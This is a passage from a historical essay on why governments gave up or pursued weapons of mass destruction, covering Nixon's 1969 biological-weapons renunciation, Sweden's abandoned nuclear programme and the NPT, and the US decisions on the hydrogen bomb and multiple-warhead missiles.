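The staff accepted that a secret attack could kill a large part of the American population, and that the country could do little about it beyond public health measures and perhaps better warning devices. But a stock of American anthrax would not help against such an attack.

Nixon chose the fourth option after the National Security Council met on 18 November. The Joint Chiefs could demand safeguards in 1963 because the test ban needed the Senate's approval. In 1969 Nixon could give the order to his own armed forces without a vote, which probably explains why he could overrule the Chiefs so easily. In February 1970 he extended the ban to toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce, although the Chiefs again wanted to keep the option to stockpile them.

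### Why the stronger state might gain

The substitute was the nuclear arsenal, which already threatened an enemy's population with destruction. Meselson had made this argument to senators in April 1969, in closed testimony published the following January as *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare*. He called germs "ridiculous" as strategic weapons for countries with nuclear ones. He argued that victims would take days to fall ill and an attack would not damage a single missile, so the attacker would face the full nuclear force of the United States. Senator Stuart Symington asked how the country would know who had attacked it. Meselson had no firm answer but replied that an attacker could not count on remaining unidentified.

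He told the senators that for poor or small countries without nuclear weapons "it is a different story". That September he expanded on this in *The United States and the Geneva Protocol of 1925*, arguing that a light aircraft could carry enough germs to kill people across several thousand square miles, and that such weapons were far simpler and cheaper to acquire than nuclear ones. If other countries came to see germs as a normal weapon, he warned, many might be able to threaten American cities. He concluded that the United States would lose nothing by giving up the first use of lethal germs, and that "our major interest is to keep other nations from acquiring them".

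Meselson traced his interest in the subject to a visit to Fort Detrick. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, he recalled hearing there that anthrax was worth developing because it would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. He realised that this was a reason for the United States not to develop it. A country that can afford nuclear weapons has an advantage over poorer ones as long as there is no cheaper way to kill on that scale.

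It is hard to tell how much this argument influenced the decision. Meselson had been Kissinger's colleague at Harvard, and Wampler reports that he gave Kissinger studies of the weapons' high risk and limited value. The October summary noted that germs were inexpensive and that almost any industrial country could produce them, but it did not give this as a reason to give up the weapons. The staff relied on the weapons' poor military value and political drawbacks. In his September paper, Meselson asked only that the United States ratify the Geneva Protocol of 1925. Nixon's decision went further, since the protocol banned the use of gas and germs in war but allowed countries to make and keep them.

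Nixon also saw a political benefit. In a diary entry that Wampler quotes, Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, wrote that Nixon wanted the White House staff to hear that his predecessor, Lyndon Johnson, "couldn't have gotten" such results.

### Why Nixon kept nerve gas

Nixon kept chemical weapons, although the same officials reviewed them in the same months and under the same public criticism as biological weapons. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) ended official use of the term "chemical and biological warfare" and split the subject into two programmes, as Laird had wanted since the summer. The United States gave up the first use of lethal and incapacitating chemicals but kept its stocks, about 30,000 tons of chemical agents at the time, for retaliation.

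Military value explains better than public anger why the United States gave up biological weapons but kept nerve gas, since it was a nerve agent that had killed the sheep. A chemical attack in Europe would force American soldiers into masks and heavy protective clothing, and officials thought that replying with chemicals would slow the enemy in the same way. Nobody had found a comparable use for biological weapons. Protest and pressure from Congress help explain why the government reviewed the programmes in 1969, and they created the "political costs" cited throughout the summary.

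The comparison also qualifies the claim that nuclear weapons were a substitute. Some officials argued that the nuclear arsenal could deter chemical attacks as well, but others disagreed. Whether one weapon can replace another depends on what the armed forces expect the original weapon to do.

The germ programme belonged to the state, so there were no dominant firms to win over. In the 1920s, however, parts of the chemical industry had joined the Army's chemical service and a veterans' organisation in opposing the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. The Senate debated the protocol then without voting, and did not approve it until 1974.

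### A treaty without inspectors

In August 1969, Britain had proposed a convention banning biological weapons. The American review found that the United States could support the British draft only if the country limited itself to defensive research, so Nixon's decision made American support for a treaty possible. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It bans countries from making or keeping these weapons, but no inspectors check that they comply. Members that suspect a violation consult one another.

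American presidents had spent five years demanding inspections of underground nuclear tests. The United States could do without inspections for biological weapons because its reasons for giving up the weapons did not depend on what other countries did. When Nixon sent the Biological Weapons Convention to the Senate in August 1972, he said it would "enhance the security of the United States" (Byron, 2012, *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy*).

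The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its own programme in secret. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, which developed germ weapons under the cover of a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who left for the United States in 1992, later said the programme employed tens of thousands of people. That figure relies on his account, but other defectors also described a very large effort.

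An accident in 1979 almost exposed the Soviet biological weapons program. An outbreak of anthrax in the city of Sverdlovsk that April and May killed between 66 and 300 people, according to Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*. The Soviet authorities seized the doctors' records and blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected a weapons accident, and the CIA asked Meselson to help assess the evidence, but the United States had no right to send inspectors. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, publicly acknowledged that military work had caused the outbreak and issued a decree banning work that violated the convention.

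Some Soviet officials apparently believed that the Americans were cheating too. Nixon's order allowed any offensive research that was necessary for defence, which foreign observers would find difficult to distinguish from a weapons programme. In 1975 a Senate committee also revealed that the CIA had disobeyed the order by keeping a small stock that included 100 grams of anthrax. Wampler thinks such revelations were probably an important motive for the Soviet programme. Biopreparat already existed by then, so the revelations cannot have started the programme, but they may well have confirmed Soviet suspicions.

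### Whether the renunciation was a mistake

Critics of the decision can argue that Nixon gave up the weapons unilaterally when he might have offered to destroy them in return for inspections. The Soviet Union broke the convention for almost two decades without penalty. The Pentagon also planned to halve its biological research budget to $10 million a year. In the first annual review of the new policy, officials warned that American intelligence on Soviet and Chinese programmes was inadequate.

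The bargaining argument is weak. Soviet leaders had offered at most three inspections a year in return for a complete end to American nuclear tests, which mattered far more to them than American anthrax, and they had withdrawn even that offer by July 1963. The criticism about defence and intelligence is stronger. The United States had decided that it could give up its own weapons without knowing whether others were complying, but it still needed to know in order to protect its population.

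Defenders reply that Soviet cheating did not make germ weapons any more useful to the United States. If the Soviet Union had attacked with anthrax, American missiles would still have been the quicker and more certain response. Keeping the programme would have cost money, risked accidents and shown other countries how to make the weapons. Meselson, who had helped to bring about the policy, wrote to the historian Niall Ferguson in 2010 that the decisions seemed "even wiser in retrospect" because biologists had learned so much more about manipulating life.

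At most, Nixon kept the United States out of an arms race based on genetic engineering, which scientists developed a few years after his 1969 decision. The New York Times (1994) credited him with acting "just in time to avert an arms race", but this is too generous because the Soviet programme did try to engineer more dangerous germs. The Soviet Union might have gone further if it had faced a real competitor.

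Meselson's larger claim, that American restraint would discourage poorer countries from developing biological weapons, is difficult to test. Iraq signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and still produced anthrax and botulinum toxin in the 1980s. Nobody can know how many other governments might have started programmes if the United States had kept its own.

The Soviet violation is a serious objection to the convention but a much weaker one to Nixon's decision. The decision was sound because the United States lost so little military advantage when the Soviets cheated. A country deciding whether to give up nuclear weapons could not rely on the same reasoning, because it would have nothing to replace them with.

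## Democracies that gave up nuclear weapons programmes, and the policy that pressed them to

By 1968 Sweden had been working towards a nuclear bomb for more than twenty years. It was a neutral country across the Baltic from the Soviet Union, with no ally pledged to defend it. Yet on 19 August that year it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most of the world's countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons.

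### How Sweden put off the decision

Small nuclear weapons became increasingly attractive to Sweden as a deterrent because it could not match Soviet conventional forces (Bergenäs, Nuclear Threat Initiative). Within weeks of the bombing of Hiroshima, the Swedish armed forces asked a new defence research agency, FOA, to study the technology. In *Sweden and the Bomb*, the historian Jonter (2001) used declassified files to reconstruct what followed.

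FOA worked on weapons, while the government-controlled company AB Atomenergi developed nuclear power. In 1949 they agreed to cooperate, and the company planned reactors that could serve both purposes. The reactors would use heavy water to sustain the chain reaction and run on Sweden's own natural uranium, which would free the country from American export controls. Some of the uranium in such a reactor turns into plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can separate for use in a bomb. By November 1955 FOA was describing a bomb that weighed about 100 kg and contained 6 kg of plutonium, and it expected production to take eight to ten years.

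Few people knew about this work until 1954, when the commander-in-chief, Nils Swedlund, publicly called for nuclear weapons. Jonter (2019), in *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb*, describes the political dispute that followed. The Conservatives wanted the bomb. The governing Social Democrats were split, and the prime minister, Tage Erlander, at first favoured it. The party's women's federation, led by Inga Thorsson, became the bomb's strongest opponent.

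In February 1956 Erlander asked his party's board to postpone the decision. He argued that the government did not yet know enough about the technical side, and that a Swedish bomb would complicate disarmament talks between the superpowers. Postponement would let supporters of a bomb continue technical preparations and opponents continue campaigning. The board agreed to wait until 1958, but Thorsson and a cabinet minister, Ulla Lindström, walked out in protest.

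By 1958 FOA had two plans ready. The "device programme" would lead to a bomb and needed 395 staff and about 120 million kronor. The "protection programme" would study how to defend Sweden against nuclear attack and needed 283 staff and about 100 million kronor. It too involved making plutonium, though not necessarily of the quality needed for weapons. That July parliament funded the protection programme without deciding whether to build a bomb. Politicians called this policy "freedom of action".

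In practice, FOA kept studying how to build a bomb. Olof Forssberg, who investigated the matter for the government, concluded that the agency had always stayed within its instructions. Jonter thinks it went too far, for instance when it asked AB Atomenergi for exact sites and costs for producing plutonium. He suspects that the government adopted the term "protection research" to escape criticism. The 1958 vote therefore restrained very little, and Sweden's early action dates from the later decisions that ended the programme.

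The delay still mattered, because opinion changed while the government waited. Swedish newspapers and magazines published almost 3,000 articles on the subject between 1954 and 1959. Thorsson organised local meetings, and in 1958 a petition by 21 writers, academics and church leaders grew into a national campaign. Its organisers barred communists from prominent roles so that opponents could not discredit it. In 1957, 40 per cent of Swedes supported a Swedish bomb and 36 per cent opposed it. By 1965, 17 per cent supported it and 69 per cent opposed it.

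Erlander had begun to have doubts in 1957. In 1961 he told his foreign minister, Östen Undén, that nuclear weapons would make Sweden more vulnerable, but he did not say so publicly. In the mid-1960s a new supreme commander, Torsten Rapp, kept asking for money for weapons research, and Erlander kept delaying, according to the National Security Archive's *Will Sweden Go Nuclear?*. The 1956 formula, which had kept the bomb possible, now let him avoid it without splitting the party.

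### Why the armed forces stopped asking

On paper, Sweden could afford nuclear weapons. An official study in 1962 estimated that 100 tactical weapons would cost between 1.1 and 2 billion kronor, including the aircraft, missiles or submarines to carry them. Building them between 1965 and 1975 would take about 5 per cent of the defence budget and, according to the study, require no significant cuts to other weapons.

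The armed services were less confident. The army and navy expected most of the nuclear money to go to the air force, and the air force worried about losing a new fighter aircraft. The Kennedy administration was also moving away from plans for massive retaliation, which led Swedish officers to reconsider how useful nuclear weapons would be. In 1965 the commander-in-chief called the bomb a political question and asked only for research funds.

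American policy made it easier for the officers to give way. In a 1960 paper on Scandinavia, since declassified, the National Security Council decided to sell Sweden modern conventional weapons, refuse it nuclear warheads and discourage it from making its own. The Council warned that building a bomb could divert money from the conventional forces that made Sweden useful to Western defence. It also said the United States should be prepared to help Sweden, as part of a NATO or United Nations response, if the Soviet bloc attacked Sweden alone.

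Jonter found no evidence that anyone told the Swedish government about this last commitment. Swedish commanders still sensed a change in the American attitude and concluded that the American nuclear umbrella now covered them. In *Sweden Without the Bomb*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Cole treats this reasoning as astonishing. Jonter's research does not support Wennstrom's claim in The Spectator that the United States had promised a nuclear guarantee. As far as the files show, the United States never offered Sweden this protection, but it worked politically as a substitute for a bomb because the people who wanted the bomb believed in it.

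The United States also affected the Swedish programme by selling enriched uranium cheaply. Enriched uranium suited light-water reactors, which cost less to run than Sweden's heavy-water design and were a poorer source of plutonium for weapons. Buyers had to accept American inspection and promise not to use the fuel for bombs. Swedish planners had wanted to make plutonium in a new reactor at Marviken, but found it made financial sense to run it on American fuel. Once they did, they could no longer use the reactor for weapons, and a bomb would require a separate, purely military one.

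Swedish officials wondered whether the low price was a tactic. In January 1963 a Swedish chemist, Jan Rydberg, asked Glenn Seaborg of the Atomic Energy Commission, who denied it but added that the United States took an extremely negative view of a Swedish bomb. Jonter left the question open in 2001 but wrote in 2019 that the price cut was meant to limit the spread of weapons. Either way, the civilian programme had stopped helping the military one by 1965.

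In its 1966 budget the government refused FOA's request for 6 million kronor to prepare for a faster start, and granted 3 million for other defence research. Jonter considers this the practical end of the plans. A 1968 defence bill stated that nuclear weapons were not in Sweden's interest, and parliament approved it before the government signed the NPT.

Jonter (2010) judges in *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968* that Sweden could by then have produced weapons within a few years. But it had no reprocessing plant or secure supply of heavy water, and FOA had used only about 0.7 kg of plutonium in all, little more than a tenth of what one bomb required. The National Interest's *Sweden* (2020) attributes the outcome mainly to delays in civilian nuclear power, which had pushed the expected date of the first bomb from 1966 to 1972. According to the 1962 study, however, Sweden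 could make up part of this time by ordering heavy water quickly, so the delay was probably decisive only because the government was in no hurry.

### Other democracies, with and without the bomb

Switzerland was also neutral, and in 1958 its government declared that the army should have nuclear weapons. Swiss voters had more direct influence than Swedish ones, but in 1962 they rejected a constitutional ban on nuclear weapons by almost two to one, and in 1963 they turned down a proposal to require a referendum before the country acquired any. Switzerland still never built a bomb. A scandal in 1964 over the cost of new fighter aircraft weakened the military's case for expensive weapons, and the government signed the NPT in 1969, though it did not ratify it until 1977. Public opposition was therefore not necessary for giving up the bomb.

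Unlike Sweden, Australia had a formal alliance with the United States, dating from 1951, but its leaders still wanted the option of having nuclear weapons. Australian officials asked Britain about buying them in the 1950s. John Gorton, who became prime minister in 1968, disliked the NPT and backed a power reactor at Jervis Bay that could have supplied plutonium. Australia signed the treaty in 1970, and Gorton's successor shelved the reactor in 1971. A change of government then helped to close the nuclear option, as the new Labor government ratified the treaty in 1973.

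Four other democracies did build nuclear weapons after the United States:

- Britain decided to make a bomb in January 1947, a few months after an American law had ended wartime cooperation on nuclear weapons, and tested one in 1952.
- France moved towards a bomb gradually in the 1950s. Its leaders trusted American protection less after the United States forced them to abandon the Suez operation in 1956. They tested a bomb in 1960.
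- Israel had no formal guarantee from anyone. It built a reactor with French help and probably had a weapon by about 1967, though it has never said so.
- India lost a border war to China in 1962, saw China test a bomb in 1964 and failed to obtain a satisfactory guarantee. It exploded its own device in 1974.

All four countries had doubts about outside protection. In each, a few ministers and officials made the main decisions in secret, before the public had much chance to object. Jonter thinks an open society gives opponents time to mobilise, because a bomb takes years to develop. Sweden supports this argument, but its public debate began only because a general chose to start one. Elections alone gave British and French voters little influence over programmes they had not heard about.

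### From Atoms for Peace to the treaty

The United States had spread some of the knowledge it later tried to control. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, a policy of sharing civilian nuclear technology with countries that promised to use it peacefully. The policy directly helped weapons research at FOA, Sweden's defence research institute. Until the summer of 1955 the Swedes expected a bomb to need at least 10 kg of plutonium. Figures released at an international conference in Geneva that year let them reduce the estimate to 6 kg. Data from a second Geneva conference, in 1958, spared them a series of experiments.

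American intelligence agencies warned in September 1961 that as uranium production and reactor sales grew, countries with no uranium of their own would probably be able to obtain it unless there were effective international controls (U.S. State Department, *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 4–3–61*).

After China's first nuclear test in October 1964, President Johnson asked a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defense, to review the whole of US policy on the spread of nuclear weapons. Officials disagreed about whether the United States could stop the spread and what it would have to sacrifice to try. The members of the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation also disagreed at first, but their report of January 1965 was unanimous. The *Gilpatrick Committee Report* (1965) called for formal treaties, for pressure on individual governments that were considering the bomb,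 and for the United States to set an example in its own policies.

The administration kept the report out of public discussion, as the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* records. One reason for caution was West Germany. Washington had proposed a NATO fleet whose nuclear missiles several allies would control jointly, partly to satisfy German demands for a say in nuclear strategy. The committee left open whether a treaty should allow such arrangements, according to the Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1965), which summarises talks between the American secretary of state and the German ambassador. The Soviet Union would not accept the fleet, and the United States eventually dropped it. Arms Control Wonk's *The Gilpatric Committee Report* (2009) called the committee's report the most important American arms control document to have received so little notice.

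The NPT, which opened for signature in July 1968, recognises only the states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. These are the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to open their nuclear facilities to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they gain access to civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear-weapon states promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Members can withdraw on the same terms as under the test ban.

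The agency's inspectors have limited power. As Wasil and colleagues explain, they can report a violation to the agency's board, which can refer it to the UN Security Council, but only the Council or individual states can punish the violator. Inspectors can also miss secret nuclear work, such as Iran's, which an opposition group exposed in 2002. Even so, inspections gave countries like Sweden a way to check on their neighbours, which the Biological Weapons Convention never provided.

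Critics have long objected that the NPT creates a privileged club. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes this complaint, along with an argument that the treaty became possible only when the superpowers, each vulnerable to the other, both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading further. The countries that wrote most of the treaty gave up the least. The United States could keep and improve its arsenal, while Sweden had to give up the option of building one.

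### Laws with penalties

India, which had not signed the NPT, tested a nuclear device in 1974. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used American heavy water. The test was a focusing event that harmed nobody, and it showed Congress how a country could use civilian nuclear aid to build a bomb. Over the next four years Congress added automatic penalties to American nonproliferation policy.

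| Law | Year | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Symington amendment | 1976 | Cut off economic and military aid to countries that supplied or received uranium-enrichment equipment without full international inspection |
| Glenn amendment | 1977 | Cut off aid over trade in reprocessing equipment, or if a country without recognised nuclear status exploded a device |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act | 1978 | Made inspection of all a country's nuclear facilities a condition of importing American reactors and fuel |

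These laws made American threats more believable because a president who wanted to overlook an ally's programme now needed a legal way to do so, though presidents sometimes found one. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 over its enrichment programme. Congress waived the penalty in 1981 because Washington needed Pakistan's help after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and Pakistan went on to build a bomb.

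In a roundtable published by the scholarly forum ISSF, a reviewer notes that Congress was more active in this area than in the rest of foreign policy, where its oversight has declined. The reviewer doubts that this activity can survive party polarisation, given how easily President Trump abandoned his predecessor's nuclear agreement with Iran.

### Protection as a substitute and as leverage

A security guarantee from a nuclear-armed state replaces some of what a bomb would provide. An attacker has to consider that state's weapons, and the protected country avoids the expense and danger of building its own. The guarantee is an imperfect substitute because the protected country does not control it. French leaders doubted that an American president would risk an American city to save a French one, and no treaty could entirely remove that doubt.

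Civilian nuclear power is a different kind of substitute. It offers electricity, expertise and some of the prestige of nuclear technology, but does not deter an invasion. A government that wants these from a foreign supplier has to accept the supplier's conditions.

Both substitutes also give the supplier leverage, because it can threaten to take them away. South Korea, then a dictatorship, began working towards a bomb in the early 1970s after the United States withdrew some of its troops. American officials warned that the programme would endanger the alliance and the financing of a power reactor. In 1976 South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French reprocessing plant, and its weapons programme gradually wound down.

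However, withdrawing a security guarantee is awkward, because an ally without American protection has more reason to want a bomb. The threat is most useful if the ally gives in before the United States has to act on it. Withholding reactor fuel is easier to carry out because it does not leave the ally exposed to attack.

### What the statistics show

Ten countries have built nuclear weapons, and five of them were democracies at the time, which makes it doubtful that democracy is much of a barrier. In *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, Sonali Singh and Christopher Way (2004) used data on 154 countries from 1945 to 2000 to estimate what made a country more likely in any year to explore, pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. They found that serious external threats raised the chances and a great power's protection lowered them, but democracy had no consistent effect.

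Ten years later, Way and Jessica Weeks (2014) divided dictatorships into types in *Making It Personal*. They found that governments dominated by one leader, with few institutions able to restrain him, were considerably more likely to pursue nuclear weapons than other governments. This suggests that checks on a leader matter, but some dictatorships have them too. All of these results rest on a small number of nuclear programmes, and reclassifying two or three countries can change them.

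The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that American sanctions have deterred governments from starting nuclear weapons programmes, and that this success is hard to see. He accepts that since the late 1970s sanctions have failed to stop programmes already under way.

Suppose twenty governments are considering building nuclear weapons, and sixteen of them depend heavily on American trade or military help. If a credible threat of sanctions deters those sixteen, the United States will impose sanctions only on the other four, which carry on because they have little to lose. Someone who counts only the sanctions imposed will find four failures and no successes, even though the policy stopped most of the programmes.

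Miller tested this argument by comparing countries around the world between 1950 and 2000, compiling a record of American sanctions, and examining the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes in detail. If he is right, dependence on the United States should have discouraged new programmes more strongly after the laws of the 1970s made the threat of sanctions credible, and he reports that it did. But the United States often protected the countries that depended on it, so some may have avoided the bomb because they felt safe. The NPT was also gaining members in the same years, which may explain part of the change. The South Korean and Taiwanese cases help because they show American officials making threats and governments responding to them.

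*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) concludes that countries with nuclear power are no more likely than others to seek or acquire the bomb. A civilian programme provides useful knowledge, but it also attracts monitoring and gives the country more to lose from sanctions. Sweden fits this well, because its engineers first planned reactors that could support a weapons programme but later wanted American fuel, which could not be used for a bomb.

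In the same ISSF roundtable on Miller's book *Stopping the Bomb*, Julia MacDonald found his account of American sanctions since the mid-1970s convincing. Threats also need a believable promise that compliance will bring relief, and Miller (2019) recommended making such relief quicker and more meaningful.

### The forecasts of 1963

On 21 March 1963 President Kennedy told reporters he was haunted by the feeling that by 1970 there might be ten nuclear powers instead of four (Gard 2012, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*). American officials were pushing ahead with plans to inspect Israel's reactor again, according to an American memo from the next day, reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *JFK & Israel's Nuclear Program* (1963). By 1970 there were six nuclear powers, counting Israel.

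Kennedy's warning drew on a secret study by McNamara, his defense secretary, who named eight countries that might have nuclear weapons by 1973.

| Country | What happened |
|---|---|
| China | Tested a bomb in 1964 |
| Israel | Probably had a weapon by about 1967 |
| India | Tested a device in 1974 and several more in 1998 |
| South Africa | Built six bombs, mostly in the 1980s, then dismantled them |
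| Sweden | Ended its programme between 1966 and 1968 |
| Australia | Ratified the NPT in 1973 |
| West Germany | Ratified the NPT in 1975 |
| Japan | Ratified the NPT in 1976 |

Two of the eight had nuclear weapons by McNamara's date, and two more built them later. Pakistan and North Korea, which he did not name, have since acquired them. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, far fewer than Kennedy feared.

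American policy explains at most part of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, because the forecast was partly wrong from the start. American officials were good at judging which countries could build a bomb but much worse at predicting which of them would. State Department analysts thought early on that West Germany and even Sweden would probably build one, and the Wilson Center notes that these fears proved unfounded. By the time McNamara put Sweden on his list, Erlander had privately turned against a Swedish bomb.

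### Democratic foresight or American power

In Sweden, domestic politics mattered most in the years when the country could most easily have chosen to build the bomb. The Social Democrats first postponed the decision in 1956, and Erlander, the prime minister, was having doubts by 1957, whereas the United States had adopted a firm policy against a Swedish bomb only by 1960. If the party had shared Erlander's initial support for the bomb, Sweden might have begun a weapons programme before American pressure became serious. Jonter finds it hard to imagine Sweden's reversal without Erlander's skilful management.

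American policy did more to make Sweden's decision to give up the bomb last. Cheap American fuel separated civilian nuclear power from the weapons programme, missile sales made Sweden dependent on American technology, and belief in American nuclear protection gave officers and Conservatives a reason to stop objecting. Swedish opponents of the bomb could win because the country seemed to lose less each year by giving it up.

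Across all the countries that considered building nuclear weapons, American power probably explains more than democracy does. American pressure also worked on South Korea, where voters had no say, while democratic government did not stop Britain, France, Israel or India. In adopting this policy, the United States was also a democracy acting on a forecast, since much of the spread that Gilpatric's committee feared had not yet happened. But the policy mainly restricted other countries. Although the United States lost reactor sales, quarrelled with allies and promised to fight on their behalf, it kept its own arsenal.

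### If the guarantees weaken

This explanation implies that allies will reconsider building nuclear weapons if they stop trusting American protection, and some have begun to reconsider. In January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol said that South Korea, now a democracy, might build its own if the threat from North Korea grew. About 70 per cent of South Koreans have supported the idea in repeated surveys. In April 2023 the United States promised to consult South Korea more closely about nuclear planning, and Yoon's government reaffirmed its commitment to the NPT.

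European leaders have mostly looked for another country to protect them. In March 2025 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, offered to discuss how France's nuclear weapons might help defend its allies. Friedrich Merz, soon to become German chancellor, wanted talks with France and Britain on the subject. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, went further and told parliament that his country should explore opportunities related to nuclear weapons.

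Sweden joined NATO in 2024, so it now has the formal guarantee that its officers could only assume in the 1960s. Rumours of a new Swedish weapons programme still circulated in 2025, but the chief of defence, Michael Claesson, denied them and said there was "no plan to restart that right now" (Allen, 2025, *Sweden's Top General Sets Record Straight on Rumors Over Nuclear Weapons Program*). An essay in International Policy Digest argues that Sweden can rely on stronger conventional forces, its Nordic partners and allied nuclear powers. Wennstrom notes that the NPT lets Sweden leave if its supreme interests are in danger.

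## Three risks on which democracies did not act early

American officials considered holding back the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and missiles with several nuclear warheads two decades later, but went ahead with both. The third failure was leaded petrol, which American companies kept selling for half a century after the lead additive had killed some of the workers who made it.

### The hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1950

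A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion in forms of hydrogen. In 1949 it existed only on paper, and American scientists called it the Super. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August that year, supporters of the Super, including Edward Teller, wanted to respond with a crash programme to build it. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) consulted its scientific advisers, whose chairman, J. Robert Oppenheimer, had led the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos.

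The General Advisory Committee (1949) answered on 30 October that a concentrated effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Only a full test could show whether a design worked. Once a design worked, its makers could increase the weapon's power almost without limit by adding deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen. None of the eight members present supported a crash programme, but they disagreed about what the United States should promise.

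Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Lee DuBridge, later Nixon's science adviser, wanted an unconditional commitment never to build the Super. They argued that using it would mean deciding to kill a vast number of civilians, and that if the Soviet Union used one, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light" but wanted to take account of the Soviet response. They proposed that the president condemn the Super and invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it.

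Three of the five AEC commissioners also advised against going ahead, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted the weapon. President Truman made the decision on 31 January 1950 in a meeting of about seven minutes. According to people who were there, he asked whether the Russians could build it, was told that they could, and concluded that he had no choice but to go ahead.

The scientists with the best access to the government had therefore agreed that a crash programme was wrong, though Teller and others outside the committee lobbied hard for one. Atomic bombs were also an available substitute, since they could already destroy cities. The committee even suggested improving this substitute by adapting atomic bombs for the battlefield and studying how to make more fissile material.

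The focusing event, however, the first Soviet atomic test, worked against restraint. In 1945 most American atomic scientists had estimated that the Soviet Union would need four or five years to build a bomb, and it took four years and six weeks. Many officials had forgotten this estimate or never heard it, so the test shocked them, in the same months that communists took power in China. It drew attention to the risk that a rival might get the hydrogen bomb first. Security framing, the condition that later helped Kennedy with the test ban, in this case favoured building the weapon.

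Voters had little part in the decision. McGeorge Bundy, who had been Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote in The New York Review of Books that the debate stayed secret until a late stage and involved only a few people. The advisory committee had asked the government to declassify enough for a public statement. A senator mentioned the weapon on television that November, and newspapers took up the story, but the advisers could not publish their reasons for opposing the weapon. An open debate might well have ended the same way, because the Soviet bomb had so alarmed the public.

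Whether a mutual ban could have worked is still disputed. Fermi and Rabi thought other countries could probably detect a test even without inspectors, and the Americans had just detected the Soviet explosion from its radioactive debris. Nobody could be confident of a design without testing it, so a test ban would have blocked the weapon at the step that was easiest to detect. According to a review of Bundy's book in The New York Review of Books, Rabi wanted something very close to a test ban, but both opponents and supporters of the Super ignored the idea. Neither government ever raised it with the other. Bundy believed they may have missed a great opportunity for arms control.

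The main objection is that Stalin would not have kept such a bargain. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who worked on the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or as stupidity. A pledge would also have let both sides do everything short of testing. Galison and Bernstein's history *In any light* opens with a quotation expressing a more general doubt, that if a hydrogen bomb was possible, people could only delay it.

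Delay might still have been worthwhile. In 1952 Oppenheimer and the engineer Vannevar Bush urged the secretary of state to postpone the first American hydrogen bomb test, advice that Oppenheimer's accusers later used against him at his security hearings. An article republished by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) argues that fallout from the test may have revealed the essential secret of the design to the Soviet Union. It also reports that the British learned the same secret from the debris of a Soviet test in 1955. Soviet weapons scientists denied learning it this way, so the claim about them remains uncertain.

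Truman approved the hydrogen bomb without first asking Stalin to agree that neither country would build it. Stalin would probably have refused or cheated, but asking would have done the United States little harm. It could have continued its theoretical work while it waited for an answer, and a Soviet test would have exposed any cheating.

### Multiple-warhead missiles, 1968 to 1972

The next weapon had a similar weak point, because it too needed visible tests. A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) carries several warheads and releases each towards a different target. The United States began flight-testing such missiles in August 1968. The silo-based Minuteman III carried three warheads, and the submarine-launched Poseidon could carry ten or more.

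Critics warned that MIRVs would make striking first more tempting. Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, all in silos, and a warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. If every missile carries one warhead, a country that fires all of its missiles destroys about 800 and has none left, while its opponent still has 200. With three warheads on each missile, the attacker can aim two at every silo using only 667 missiles. It destroys about 960 and has 333 left, while its opponent has about 40. In a crisis, each government would then have reason to fire before the other did.

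The experts agreed less than they had in 1949. Herbert York, a former head of research at the Pentagon, was among the scientists who opposed the new missiles. Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation at the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), also wanted a ban. But the Joint Chiefs defended the programme, as did John Foster, who had opposed the test ban in 1963 and now ran Pentagon research.

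Many members of Congress wanted to stop the tests. In July 1969, for instance, the Congressional Record listed a House resolution by Florence Dwyer seeking an agreement with the Soviet Union to limit strategic weapons and suspend test flights of re-entry vehicles. Edward Brooke of Massachusetts led the campaign in the Senate, which approved his resolution by 72 votes to 6 on 9 April 1970. By then it had grown into a request that the president propose a mutual halt to the deployment of all strategic nuclear weapons. The resolution was not binding. Congress kept paying for the missiles, and the first Minuteman IIIs entered their silos in North Dakota that June.

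Part of the explanation is bureaucratic momentum. Development of MIRVs had begun in the mid-1960s, and by 1968 each important group in the Pentagon had its own reason to want them. The Air Force could cover more targets without buying more missiles, and the Navy gained a larger role for its submarines. Robert McNamara, as secretary of defense, had used MIRVs as an argument against building a bigger missile force. To stop the programme, a president would have had to disappoint all of them at once. Underground testing had compensated the weapons laboratories in 1963, but nobody had a comparable concession to offer the armed services.

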